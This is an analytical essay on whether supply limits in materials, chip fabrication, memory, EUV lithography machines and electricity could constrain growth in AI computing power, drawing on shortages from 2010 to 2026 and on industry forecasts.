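In July 2019, during a political dispute with South Korea, Japan itself restricted exports by requiring a separate licence for each shipment there of three materials, including hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers, and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that captures a chip's pattern. South Korean memory makers drew on their stocks and kept producing. Local companies soon made more hydrogen fluoride, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Photoresist was harder to replace. The Machine Behind AI's *Cross-Cutting Analysis*,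 a self-published guide for investors, still puts Japanese companies' share of the supply at 91%, a figure best treated as rough.

China's controls on gallium and germanium lasted longer and left better records. Exporters needed licences from August 2023, and in December 2024 Beijing banned sales to the United States altogether, widely seen as retaliation for American limits on chip exports. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025), relaying Reuters, reported that the ban caused shortages and led some companies to bring in supplies through third countries. Schnebele's figures suggest that the detour worked:

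| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of gallium metal, tonnes | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| Reported consumption, tonnes | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Average import price, dollars per kilogram | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |

In the year of the ban, American imports of gallium more than doubled and consumption rose slightly. The price was 59% higher than in 2023 and 34% higher than in 2022, but all the imports together cost only about $15 million, a trivial sum for the industries that use the metal. Even before the ban, only 18% of the imports came directly from China. The rest came from countries such as Canada, Japan and Germany, which could refine Chinese metal or recover gallium from factory scrap.

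A customer banned from buying a material can still get it through other countries that are allowed to buy it. China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 seemed designed to prevent this. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reports that even a foreign company shipping from a third country would have needed Beijing's permission if its goods contained more than 0.1% Chinese material. China had already required licences since April for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell for three months in a row, then rose by 75% between September and October.

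China never fully applied the October rules. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, Beijing suspended the rules until 10 November 2026 and its ban on gallium exports to the United States until 27 November 2026. It later extended both suspensions by two months, the first on 9 November, to 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported, and the second on 24 November, to 27 January 2027. The licensing system and a ban on sales to American military users remain in place, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

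In these disputes a ministry decides how long a shortage lasts, because it can start or end one by issuing a short notice. This makes it harder to build alternative sources of supply. A company that opens a gallium plant outside China, for example, has to worry that Chinese metal will return and undercut it. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) reported that none of the Western projects would reach large-scale production within a year.

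Governments have therefore offered to share the risk. The United States awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste. In July 2026 the mining company Teck agreed terms for up to $400 million of Canadian investment to expand its output of germanium, gallium and antimony (Mining Weekly, 2026). The largest new source of gallium may be the aluminium company Alcoa's Wagerup refinery in Western Australia. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* puts the refinery's planned output at about 100 tonnes a year and quotes Alcoa's chief executive as saying that other refineries could do the same if the economics supported it.

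The United States could also use more of what its own mines dig up. Holley (2025), in *By-product recovery from US metal mines could reduce import reliance*, estimated that recovering 90% of the by-products at existing mines could meet nearly all domestic demand for critical minerals. Recovering even 1% would reduce imports substantially. New mines would take decades on average, so adding recovery equipment to existing ones looks faster.

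### Losses from war and weather

Negotiation can't repair a plant damaged by a missile or a flood. According to The Machine Behind AI, Ukraine supplied roughly 50% to 70% of the neon used in chipmaking before Russia invaded in February 2022 and the main purification plants stopped. Prices rose several-fold, but the big fabs kept running because chipmakers had stocks and could recycle some of the gas from their lasers while suppliers elsewhere expanded. Prices had eased by 2023.

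The mines at Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, have an even larger share of their market, supplying 70% to 90% of the high-purity quartz that the chip industry uses, according to the same guide. No other known deposit is as pure. In late September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded the district and cut its power and transport, and both mining companies stopped work. They restarted within weeks, and no chip shortage followed. The quartz was unharmed, and the companies that make crucibles had enough in stock to wait for the repairs, though a two-year closure would have been much harder to withstand.

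The helium shortage of 2026 came closer to such a test. At the start of March, Iranian strikes and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped exports from Qatar, which had produced about a third of the world's helium the year before (63 million of 190 million cubic metres). Fabs use helium to cool wafers and equipment and to find leaks in vacuum chambers, and Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reported that it has no viable substitute for these uses. Helium is also hard to store because it is shipped as a liquid that slowly boils away. One producer said it usually has to reach the customer within about 45 days of liquefaction.

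Chipmakers in Asia were vulnerable because they relied heavily on Qatar for helium. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, found that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imports of helium and similar gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea got nearly 65% of its helium from Qatar, according to Jacobs, in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*. The 2022 neon shortage was a warning to the whole industry and prompted South Korea to look for more suppliers, but Taiwan became more dependent on Qatar.

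Within weeks, the spot price of helium had risen by 50% to 100%, depending on the analyst's estimate. Most buyers have long-term contracts, so they faced rationing and surcharges instead. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes a letter in which the American supplier Airgas offered one customer at most half of its normal volume. Airgas also added a surcharge of $13.50 per hundred cubic feet, about 40% of the 2025 base price in USGS's *Helium and Rare Gases* (2026).

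The consultant Phil Kornbluth expected suppliers to give hospitals all the helium they needed for MRI scanners and chipmakers perhaps 95% of what they needed, with deeper cuts for welders, divers and party balloons (Zawya, *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*). The memory maker SK Hynix said it had adequate stocks, and TSMC expected no significant short-term effect. By July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. Two weeks later, Wang's *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026) described the risk of depending on American supply.

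Qatar said that the strikes had cut its annual helium exports by 14% and that repairs could take up to five years. Qatar supplied a third of the world's helium, so this was a loss of less than 5% of world supply. USGS's *Helium* (2025) reports that world production grew by 4% in 2024, and it also notes three new plants in Canada and companies exploring deposits that contain no natural gas. One or two ordinary years of growth would replace the loss. The blockade had a much larger effect because it stopped the other 86% of Qatar's exports.

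### A shortage caused by growth

The base on which a finished processor sits contains a cloth woven from special glass, which barely expands when heated and so keeps the package flat. The Japanese company Nittobo makes most of the best grade. The cloth ran short without any plant closure or export ban, because demand for AI processors, which have unusually large packages, outgrew Nittobo's output. The shortage continued into 2026, with major new capacity not due until 2027.

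The same base contains thin layers of insulating film, nearly all of it from another Japanese company, Ajinomoto. The Machine Behind AI estimates that about $50 worth of film goes into a $40,000 module and that a halt at Ajinomoto would stop production of these bases worldwide in four to six weeks. Competitors have apparently tried to match the film for more than 15 years. The film is such a small part of the module's cost that customers would gladly pay several times the price, but paying more wouldn't help if the alternatives don't work.

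| Material and year | Supply at risk | Disruption | Price | Duration | What buyers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths to Japan, 2010 | China mined over 90% | Shipments stalled in a territorial dispute | Several-fold rise by 2011, then a fall | About two months | Used less, financed an Australian producer |
| Photoresist and hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, 2019 | Japan made about 90% of photoresist | A licence for every shipment | Delay mattered more than price | Controls lifted in 2023 | Used stocks, made more hydrogen fluoride at home |
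| Neon, 2022 | 50–70% from Ukraine | War stopped purification plants | Several-fold rise | Eased by 2023 | Used stocks, recycled, found new suppliers |
| Gallium and germanium, from 2023 | China made 99% of primary gallium | Licences, then a ban on sales to the US | US gallium imports up 59% from 2023 to 2025 | Ban in force for 11 months, on hold to 27 January 2027 | Bought through third countries |
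| High-purity quartz, 2024 | 70–90% from Spruce Pine | Hurricane stopped both producers | No lasting rise | Weeks | Used stocks |
| Rare earths, 2025 | China had 69% of output, 85% of processing | Licences from April, wider rules in October | Sharp rises outside China for some metals | October rules on hold to 10 January 2027 | Applied for licences, sought other suppliers |
| Helium, 2026 | A third from Qatar | War stopped production and shipping | Spot price up 50–100% | Months, with 14% of Qatar's exports lost for up to five years | Used stocks, switched to American supply |
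| Glass cloth and insulating film, 2026 | One main Japanese maker of each | Demand outgrew the supply of cloth | Higher for cloth | New cloth capacity due in 2027 | Competed for cloth, tested other makers |

### Covering a loss and growing tenfold

Material shortages between 2010 and 2026 never stopped the chip industry for long, which is evidence against expecting the next export ban to end the AI boom. But buyers mostly got through them by means that work only when part of the supply is lost and demand stays roughly at its existing level.

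American users held about 3.4 tonnes of gallium at the end of 2025, enough for about nine weeks, or less than a week if they used ten times as much. Outbidding other customers also has a limit. When a third of the world's helium supply was missing, fabs could still get 95% of their helium because other users went without. If chipmaking took a quarter of all helium, for example, it could quadruple its use by taking everyone else's share, but after that its use could grow only as fast as total supply. Rerouting shipments through Canada or Japan doesn't increase the total supply of metal.

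New production does add supply, so it is better evidence about growth. Gallium output grew by about 19% a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, it would take about 13 years to grow tenfold, and doing so in five years would require growth of about 58% a year. A new source the size of Wagerup would add about 11% to world output, so tenfold growth would take about 80 of them.

Ten times the 2025 output of gallium would be about 9,000 tonnes a year, near the top of Frenzel's 2016 range for the supply ceiling and three times the bottom. Any growth in bauxite mining since 2016 will have raised that range somewhat, but a tenfold increase would still mean extracting gallium at a large share of the world's alumina refineries.

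But producers can build quickly when they have a reason to. The USGS estimates that the world's capacity to extract primary gallium rose from about 1,100 tonnes in 2024 to 1,700 tonnes in 2025, almost entirely in China. Existing plants could nearly double their output. The 55% increase in capacity in one year is close to the rate needed for tenfold growth, though changes in how the USGS made its estimates may account for part of it.

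A tenfold increase in AI computing power is also unlikely to require ten times as much of every material. At the growth rates in AI 2027's forecast, computing power would increase tenfold in just under three years, but the number of chips would rise only about fourfold, because each chip would be more powerful. AI chips account for only part of the industry's demand for most materials, so total demand would rise less than fourfold. However, some uses will require more material per wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that each wafer now takes more helium, as fabs print more layers with EUV machines.

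The record gives the sceptics little support either, because a scare that passed is weak evidence of a lasting limit. The Machine Behind AI makes the strongest version of the claim, asserting that for Spruce Pine, Ajinomoto and three makers of chips or chip equipment, "infinite capital offers no workaround" within the period that matters to investors. That may be true of replacing these suppliers, but it doesn't mean they can't expand. Depending on a sole supplier makes the industry fragile, because one fire or flood can stop everyone. Whether it also slows the industry's growth depends on how quickly that supplier can build more plants, and Ajinomoto can build a second film factory even if no competitor ever succeeds.

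Most of these shortages led to a price spike and some rationing, but fabs kept running. People who think the limits are lasting and people who think they are temporary would both have predicted roughly this, so these cases do little to settle who is right. The glass cloth shortage is more useful evidence because it came from growth in demand. The industry wanted much more of a material it had used for years. It had plenty of money and the supplier knew how to make the cloth, but it still had to wait for new production lines.

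An AI that exceeded human experts might find a substitute for the cloth or a cheaper way to purify gallium, but chipmakers would still have to test the new material on real wafers before using it in a $40,000 module. Materials production has so far been among the easier parts of the supply chain to expand, because its plants are small and cheap compared with a fab.

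## 2023 to 2026: how fast the supply of advanced chips can grow

A leading-edge fab is much harder to build than a plant that makes gas or film. The Samsung engineer says one costs $10 billion to $25 billion, most of it for the machines inside. Since 2023, buyers of AI processors have faced a series of shortages, and by 2026 the worst were of the chips themselves.

### How a wafer becomes a processor

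Fabs build the chips on a wafer in layers. For each layer, one machine covers the wafer with a thin film and another coats the film with photoresist. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the wafer from a mask, which works like a stencil. The light changes the photoresist wherever it lands, so the fab can wash part of the coating away and leave the pattern behind. Other machines cut the pattern into the film and clean the wafer for the next layer. The lowest layers become transistors, the switches that do the calculating, and the upper ones become the wires that connect them.

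Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip supply chain. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, he says that a 3nm wafer has about 70 of these lithography layers, of which about 20 need an EUV machine. (Names like "3nm" refer to a generation of manufacturing and no longer to the size of anything on the chip.) He says each pattern must line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres, even though dozens of other steps come between the two exposures.

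A wafer takes months to make because its layers have to go on in order. At an average of a day and a half per layer, 70 layers would take 105 days. Extra machines let a fab work on more wafers at once and shorten the queues between steps, but each wafer's layers still have to go on one at a time. After the last layer, the fab tests the chips and cuts them apart, and a packaging plant mounts the good ones beside stacks of memory that another fab has made in much the same way.

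### Why a new process needs trial runs

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, starts low in a new process. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each step ruins one chip in a thousand, only about 37% of the chips survive. Reducing the loss at each step to one in ten thousand raises that to about 90%. A fab therefore has to make every step nearly perfect before it can make money.

Real wafers are worse than this because the steps affect each other. The Samsung engineer, whose job is improving yield, gives the example of a changed setting at step 50 that causes defects at step 350. Sensors may miss the cause. Some faults appear only when a fab goes from a few test wafers to a thousand a day, and others are of a kind nobody has seen before. No simulation can yet predict all these faults, so fabs still need trial runs.

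An AI could need fewer rounds of experiments by learning more from each failed batch than people do and trying many adjustments at once on different wafers. But if a complete run takes three months, even two consecutive rounds take half a year. Kelly's argument about ageing applies here in a milder form, since the experiments are slow but nothing requires a fab to do as many as it does now.

### From packaging to memory

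In 2023 advanced packaging was in shortest supply. TSMC could make more AI processors than it could join to their memory with its CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") method. That shortage eased because packaging is much simpler than making chips. The next worry was electricity and data centres, which companies can also expand fairly quickly. Patel mentions a data centre that Amazon built in eight months, whereas a fab takes two to three years.

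Packaging capacity is still tight. In October 2026 TSMC's finance chief said that demand for CoWoS packaging remained strong and that the company would work with customers to provide enough of it (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). TSMC already makes packages five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is working on larger ones at nine and fourteen times that area (张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*). A bigger package holds more silicon and memory, so solving the packaging shortage uses up chips faster.

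For several years, chipmakers met the demand for AI chips partly by making fewer chips for phones and PCs, which used to take most of their output. Patel thinks they can shift little more production this way, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. He argues that making more AI chips will now require more fabs.

Memory is an example of how long new capacity takes to build. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as regular DRAM. The memory makers lost money in 2023 and had built almost no new fabs for several years. They decided to build after prices rose, but new fabs take two years, so Patel expected little new capacity before late 2027 or 2028.

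SK Hynix expects the shortage to last longer. In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, the chairman of its parent group, said that wafer supply was more than 20% below demand and that adding more would take at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026)). In July the company's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history and that demand would exceed the company's capacity even beyond 2030 (CNA's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027* (2026)). In August he said the shortage could last through the end of 2030 (The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026), from Reuters) and predicted a "more balanced" market after that (Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*).

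The company repeated the 2030 forecast in October, when it reported record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion (Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). It has an interest in such a forecast, since customers who expect five years of shortage will sign long contracts at high prices. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, so customers have committed their own money to the forecast for those two years. The forecast is much weaker for 2030, because fabs that companies start now will be running by then, and memory booms have often ended in gluts. Kwak argues that future busts will be milder because makers now tailor much of their memory to particular customers.

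Phones and PCs can probably give up more memory than Patel's remark about Nvidia suggests. By his own account, consumer devices still took more than half of all memory in early 2026. He projected that phone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027, mostly among cheap models. The research firm Gartner expected a drop of 8.4% in 2026. Even if Patel is right, phone makers must give up three or four bits of ordinary memory to free enough wafer area for one bit of stacked memory.

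At TSMC the shift from phones is further along. High-performance computing, which includes AI processors and other server chips, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21% (Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Revenue from high-performance computing could grow by a little under half if it replaced all of TSMC's other sales. After that, it could grow only as fast as TSMC's total revenue.

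TSMC is certainly trying to grow. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026 and has nearly 25 building projects under way. It expects its capacity for 2nm chips, the newest kind, to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). That is growth from a small base, since 2nm chips made up 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter. The same companies' plans for other plants give an idea of when relief might come:

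| Company and site | Product | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | Leading-edge chips | Production from third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju, South Korea | Packaging and testing of high-bandwidth memory | Building complete at end of 2027 |
| TSMC, additional fab in Tainan, Taiwan | 3nm chips | Production in first half of 2028 |
| TSMC, second fab in Japan | 3nm chips | Production in 2028 |
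| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | DRAM | Online by 2028 |
| Micron, Hiroshima, Japan | High-bandwidth memory | First output in 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | Packaging of high-bandwidth memory | Production from third quarter of 2029 |

SK Hynix broke ground in Indiana in August 2026, so even a packaging plant can take three years to reach volume production.

### EUV machines per gigawatt

Patel expects the limit to move again by 2028 or 2029, from buildings to the EUV machines inside them. An EUV machine drops beads of tin and hits each one three times with a laser, which makes the tin give off extreme ultraviolet light. A series of nearly perfect mirrors carries the light to the mask and on to the wafer. During each exposure, the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions at accelerations of about nine times gravity, and the machine must control their positions to less than a nanometre.

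ASML gets the light source from San Diego, the stage that moves the mask from Connecticut, and the mirrors from the German company Zeiss, where Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people do this work. The wider supply chain has more than ten thousand members. According to the Samsung engineer's sources, assembly takes four or five months, and installation brings the total to seven to nine because ASML has to take each machine apart, fly it to the customer and reassemble it.

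ASML (2026) reports a capacity of around 65 standard EUV machines for 2026, and it sold 17 in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The engineer correctly gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a year in one place, but mistakenly gives it as 65 a quarter in another. ASML did sell 67 new lithography machines in the first quarter, but most were older and simpler types.

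How many AI chips can 65 machines a year support? Patel estimated what it takes to fill a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin processors, which the company was due to start shipping in 2026. It needs about 55,000 wafers of 3nm chips, 6,000 of 5nm chips and 170,000 of DRAM. Each trip of a wafer through an EUV machine counts as one pass:

55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes for the 3nm chips

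1.1 million + about 0.9 million for the 5nm chips and memory = 2 million passes

75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% running time ≈ 590,000 passes per machine per year

2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this to three and a half machines working for a year. The machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. Doubling the price of EUV machines would therefore add little more than 2% to the cost of a gigawatt, and less in practice, since they last many years. AI companies could easily afford more of them if ASML could make more.

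ASML's customers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. Patel expected about 700 by the end of 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week, which would take about a quarter of that capacity. So the supply of EUV machines wouldn't prevent one company from carrying out even very ambitious plans, but it would prevent five or six companies from carrying out the same plans at once.

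The estimate assumes 75 wafers an hour, but older machines are slower, and it leaves out improvements to the machines. A bigger uncertainty is how many machines ASML will build. In March, Patel thought even a very aggressive expansion would raise output only to 80 machines in 2027 and a little over 100 by the end of the decade. In July, ASML announced plans to add 30% in 2027, which makes about 85, and said it was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would make about 110. By October it was considering further increases, because some customers wanted to order machines for 2030. If the 2028 increase goes ahead, ASML will reach Patel's end-of-decade figure two years early.

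Patel says that much of the delay comes from disbelief. AI companies forecast enormous demand, their suppliers plan for somewhat less, and the suppliers' suppliers plan for even less, because they remember earlier busts. Companies can remove this limit by changing their minds, though only after a year or two of building. The number of people who can polish an EUV mirror is a harder limit, and an order for 2030 doesn't remove it by itself.

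### The Samsung engineer's estimate

AI that exceeded human experts would presumably help with all of this, and the Samsung engineer is one of the few people to have guessed by how much. The engineer guessed that AI doing office work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in the supply of advanced chips from 14%, a forecast by the industry association SEMI, to between 16.8% and 18.2%. Growth for chips of all kinds would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%.

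Both ranges come from raising the usual growth rate by 20% to 30%. Over five years, capacity would grow 1.93-fold at the usual 14% a year, 2.17-fold at 16.8% and 2.31-fold at 18.2%, so the AI would increase final capacity by only 13% to 20%. Over the two to three years the engineer had in mind, the gain would be 5% to 11%.

The engineer expects AI to save a lot of time in some kinds of work. Process and equipment engineers might finish their tasks 100 to 1,000 times faster. Better scheduling could take three to six months off the construction of a fab, which now takes 18 to 38 months. The engineer doesn't regard the shortage of technicians as a serious limit, because AI could help train them and an entry-level course lasts only eight to ten weeks. Physical delays would remain, including the weeks or months that new equipment has to run before some of its faults appear.

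Humanoid robots would add little to chip output. Even a perfectly reliable robot might raise a fab's output by less than 1%, because leading-edge fabs already move and process wafers automatically, and people mainly maintain and repair the machines. A robot that confused two similar seals could wreck an expensive tool, so fabs would test it for months before relying on it.

The engineer claims 70% to 80% confidence in this account of the bottlenecks, based on more than three years of building AI for fabs, but much less confidence in the assumptions about AI. The engineer discloses using Claude Sonnet 4.5 heavily for research and writing, but wrote most of the parts on robots and growth constraints by hand. The engineer reviewed every line and double-checked the many sources the model found, but missed the error about ASML's output.

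Several discoveries would change the engineer's mind:

- simulations that predict yield without running wafers
- a rise in ASML's output from about 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years
- concrete that reaches full strength in hours
- a different way of printing chips that companies could quickly produce at scale
- past cases in which automation removed the need for trial and error in a complicated physical process

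None of these had happened by late 2026. ASML plans to reach about 110 machines in two years, roughly half of what the engineer asks for, though its plans don't depend on superhuman AI.

The list of delays is convincing, but the growth rates don't follow from it. Long construction times delay growth but don't limit its eventual rate. If companies started twice as many fabs each year, and could equip them, capacity would eventually double every year too, with a three-year lag. The engineer's figures are plausible for the next two or three years, but they are little guide to year five, when the fabs that AI had persuaded people to start, or helped them equip, would be coming into use.

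The 14% figure may be low even without such AI. Going from about 275 EUV machines to 700 in five years means growth of about 20% a year. Wafer capacity may grow more slowly, because newer chips tend to need more EUV passes. But ordinary commercial demand seems able to speed up the industry by about as much as the engineer expects from AGI.

### Why computing power has outgrown the fabs

A rough calculation can separate the effect of better chips from that of AI's rising share of the wafers. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year. Dividing that by 1.14 to account for the growth of the fabs leaves about 2.2. Dividing again by 1.35, AI 2027's forecast of the yearly gain from better chips, leaves about 1.6, most of which must come from AI taking a larger share of the wafers.

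That share may have little room left to rise. Patel expected American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. At three and a half EUV machines per gigawatt, that would occupy about 70 machines, or roughly a quarter of those in use. If AI's share grew 1.6-fold a year, it would reach 100% in about three years starting from a quarter, or in a year and a half starting from 50%. Phones, cars and ordinary servers will keep some of the capacity, so the share would stop rising sooner than that.

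Once the share stops rising, only the other two factors would drive growth. The computing power that companies add would then grow by about 54% a year (1.14 × 1.35 ≈ 1.54) instead of 150%, and would double in about 19 months instead of nine. With the engineer's most optimistic figure for AI-assisted fabs, growth would be about 60% a year. That would still be very fast for most industries, but anyone who extends the post-2024 trend to 2030 is assuming that another source of growth will replace the rising share.

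Chips have also become faster by using lower precision. AI programs can work with coarser numbers than most scientific programs, and a chip can do more calculations when each number takes up fewer bits. Nvidia designed its A100 processor mainly for 16-bit numbers, the H100 for 8-bit and Rubin for 4-bit and 6-bit. This can't go on much longer, since a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Epoch AI measures computing power by 8-bit speed, so the 2.5-fold growth doesn't include the gain from moving from 8 bits to 4.

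Better design has more room to improve performance. Patel compared Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, with the Blackwell chips that followed it. Both come from the same generation of fabs, and Blackwell does two or three times as much arithmetic. But he estimates that Blackwell performs about twenty times better when running large open models such as DeepSeek at 100 tokens a second. A large model runs on many chips at once, and data moves about ten times more slowly between neighbouring chips than inside one, and ten times more slowly again between racks of servers. Most of Blackwell's advantage comes from keeping the data closer together.

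Some of the apparent progress in chips comes from using more silicon. A Blackwell processor contains two large chips, and its successor Rubin Ultra will have four. Each chip takes up wafer space, so a module with twice the computing power may need twice the fab capacity. Progress in shrinking transistors has slowed. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a sceptical essay, points out that a transistor on a "2nm" chip actually measures closer to 45 nanometres. Even so, the essay forecasts at least 25 more years of improvement.

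### Ways round the shortage

Companies might be able to make more AI chips by using older fabs. The world has plenty of capacity for 7nm chips, and a fab can print them without EUV by using deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which have to expose the finest layers several times. ASML can build about 130 of the most advanced DUV machines a year, twice its EUV output, and Chinese fabs already make 7nm chips with them. In an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the 7nm A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as an early Blackwell chip. He suggested that if older fabs can supply chips a third as good, they might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts of AI chips.

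His guest replied that the gap is far wider than a third, because spreading a model over more and weaker chips means more slow traffic between them. But the guest's own best example supports the case for older processes. If Hopper and Blackwell differ twentyfold on the same process, then design matters a great deal, and designers could apply some of what they have learned to new 7nm chips. He accepted that they could port some of the improvements, and that buyers might turn to older fabs if they became desperate enough for computing power. Those chips would use more electricity for the same work.

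Ordinary DRAM could similarly replace the stacked kind, and a wafer would then yield about four times as many bits. But ordinary DRAM delivers only 64 to 128 gigabytes a second through 13 millimetres of the processor's edge, 20 to 40 times less than the 2.5 terabytes or so from a stack of the memory in Rubin. Most of the processor would sit idle, waiting for data. Patel of SemiAnalysis doubts that customers want a slower AI at a lower price. That may be true of programmers in 2026, but speed matters less for an AI that is waiting three months for a batch of wafers.

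Memory makers also plan to stack the memory cells themselves, perhaps by the end of the decade. Each EUV pass would then produce many more bits, but the makers would first have to replace much of the equipment in their fabs.

AI-aided chip design looks more promising than building fabs faster, because existing fabs can make new designs. The sceptical essay argues that current AI is unlikely to transform chip design. Deciding where to place millions of components and how to wire them together is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can find the best answer to every large case in a reasonable time. Google's AI design tool shortened the wires on one of its chips by 6.2%, a useful gain, but one that a company can make only once.

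NP-hardness is a weaker objection than it sounds, because human designers face the same problem and settle for a good layout instead of the best one. An AI only has to find better layouts than they do. It could also rethink what the chip does, as Blackwell's designers did. If AI let the industry make two years of progress in chips every year, the factor of 1.35 would become about 1.82, and even with fabs growing at 14%, the computing power that companies add would double each year. This effect would be much larger than the one the Samsung engineer expects from AI inside the fabs. But the scenario is optimistic, since part of the 1.35 comes from new manufacturing processes, which need trial runs, and every new design still has to spend months in the fab.

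Rival ways of printing chips are further off. Several companies are working on particle accelerators that would produce EUV light or X-rays, but the industry has considered and rejected X-ray lithography twice, according to the essay. Electron beams can draw finer patterns than light can, but they are too slow for mass production, though researchers are trying to use thousands of beams at once. Patel thinks a simple replacement for EUV by 2030 is very unlikely. EUV worked in some form in the early 2010s and took another five to seven years to reach mass production. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt even High-NA EUV, ASML's improved version, until 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough.

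The last way round is to build much larger fabs. Elon Musk has proposed a "Terafab" that would process a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. Patel thinks Musk could put up the building in a year or two but doubts that he could quickly develop a process to run in it, because that takes experience that only TSMC, Intel and Samsung have. In October 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed that the company was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant. TSMC could supply the missing experience, but the fab would also need EUV machines. If it made only 3nm chips, a million wafers a month would require 240 million EUV passes a year, or about 400 machines. That is more than existed worldwide in early 2026, and about six years of ASML's output at the 2026 rate.

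## 2024 to 2026: electricity for data centres

The chips from a Terafab would need electricity to run. In 2024 several forecasters expected electricity to be harder to supply than chips, because American electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade and AI developers wanted single sites that would each use as much power as a city.

### Two forecasts from 2024

Developers had been using about four times as much computation each year to train their largest models. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether this could go on. At that rate, a training run (the long computation that produces a model) would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 probably took. The paper estimated how much power, hardware and data a developer might have by then, and how large a run each would allow. It also estimated how large a run would be possible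 given latency, the unavoidable delay in each step of training.

| Limit | Supply for one training run by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
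| Latency | Does not apply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency matters because a model learns in steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. Extra chips let a developer process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount, adding more data to a step brings little benefit.

The power estimate started from Llama 3.1, a model that Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each H100 needed about 1,700 watts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power again, and runs to last three times as long:

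16,000 processors × 1,700 watts ≈ 27 MW

5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 210 times more power

210 × 27 MW ≈ 6 GW

This was more than Epoch AI expected any one site to have, so the developer would have to spread the run over several data centres. Distance would not prevent that, because even over an 11,000 km loop of fibre, signals would take only about a tenth of a second per step, allowing 240 million steps in 300 days. Epoch AI concluded that the 2030 run was probably feasible, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips.

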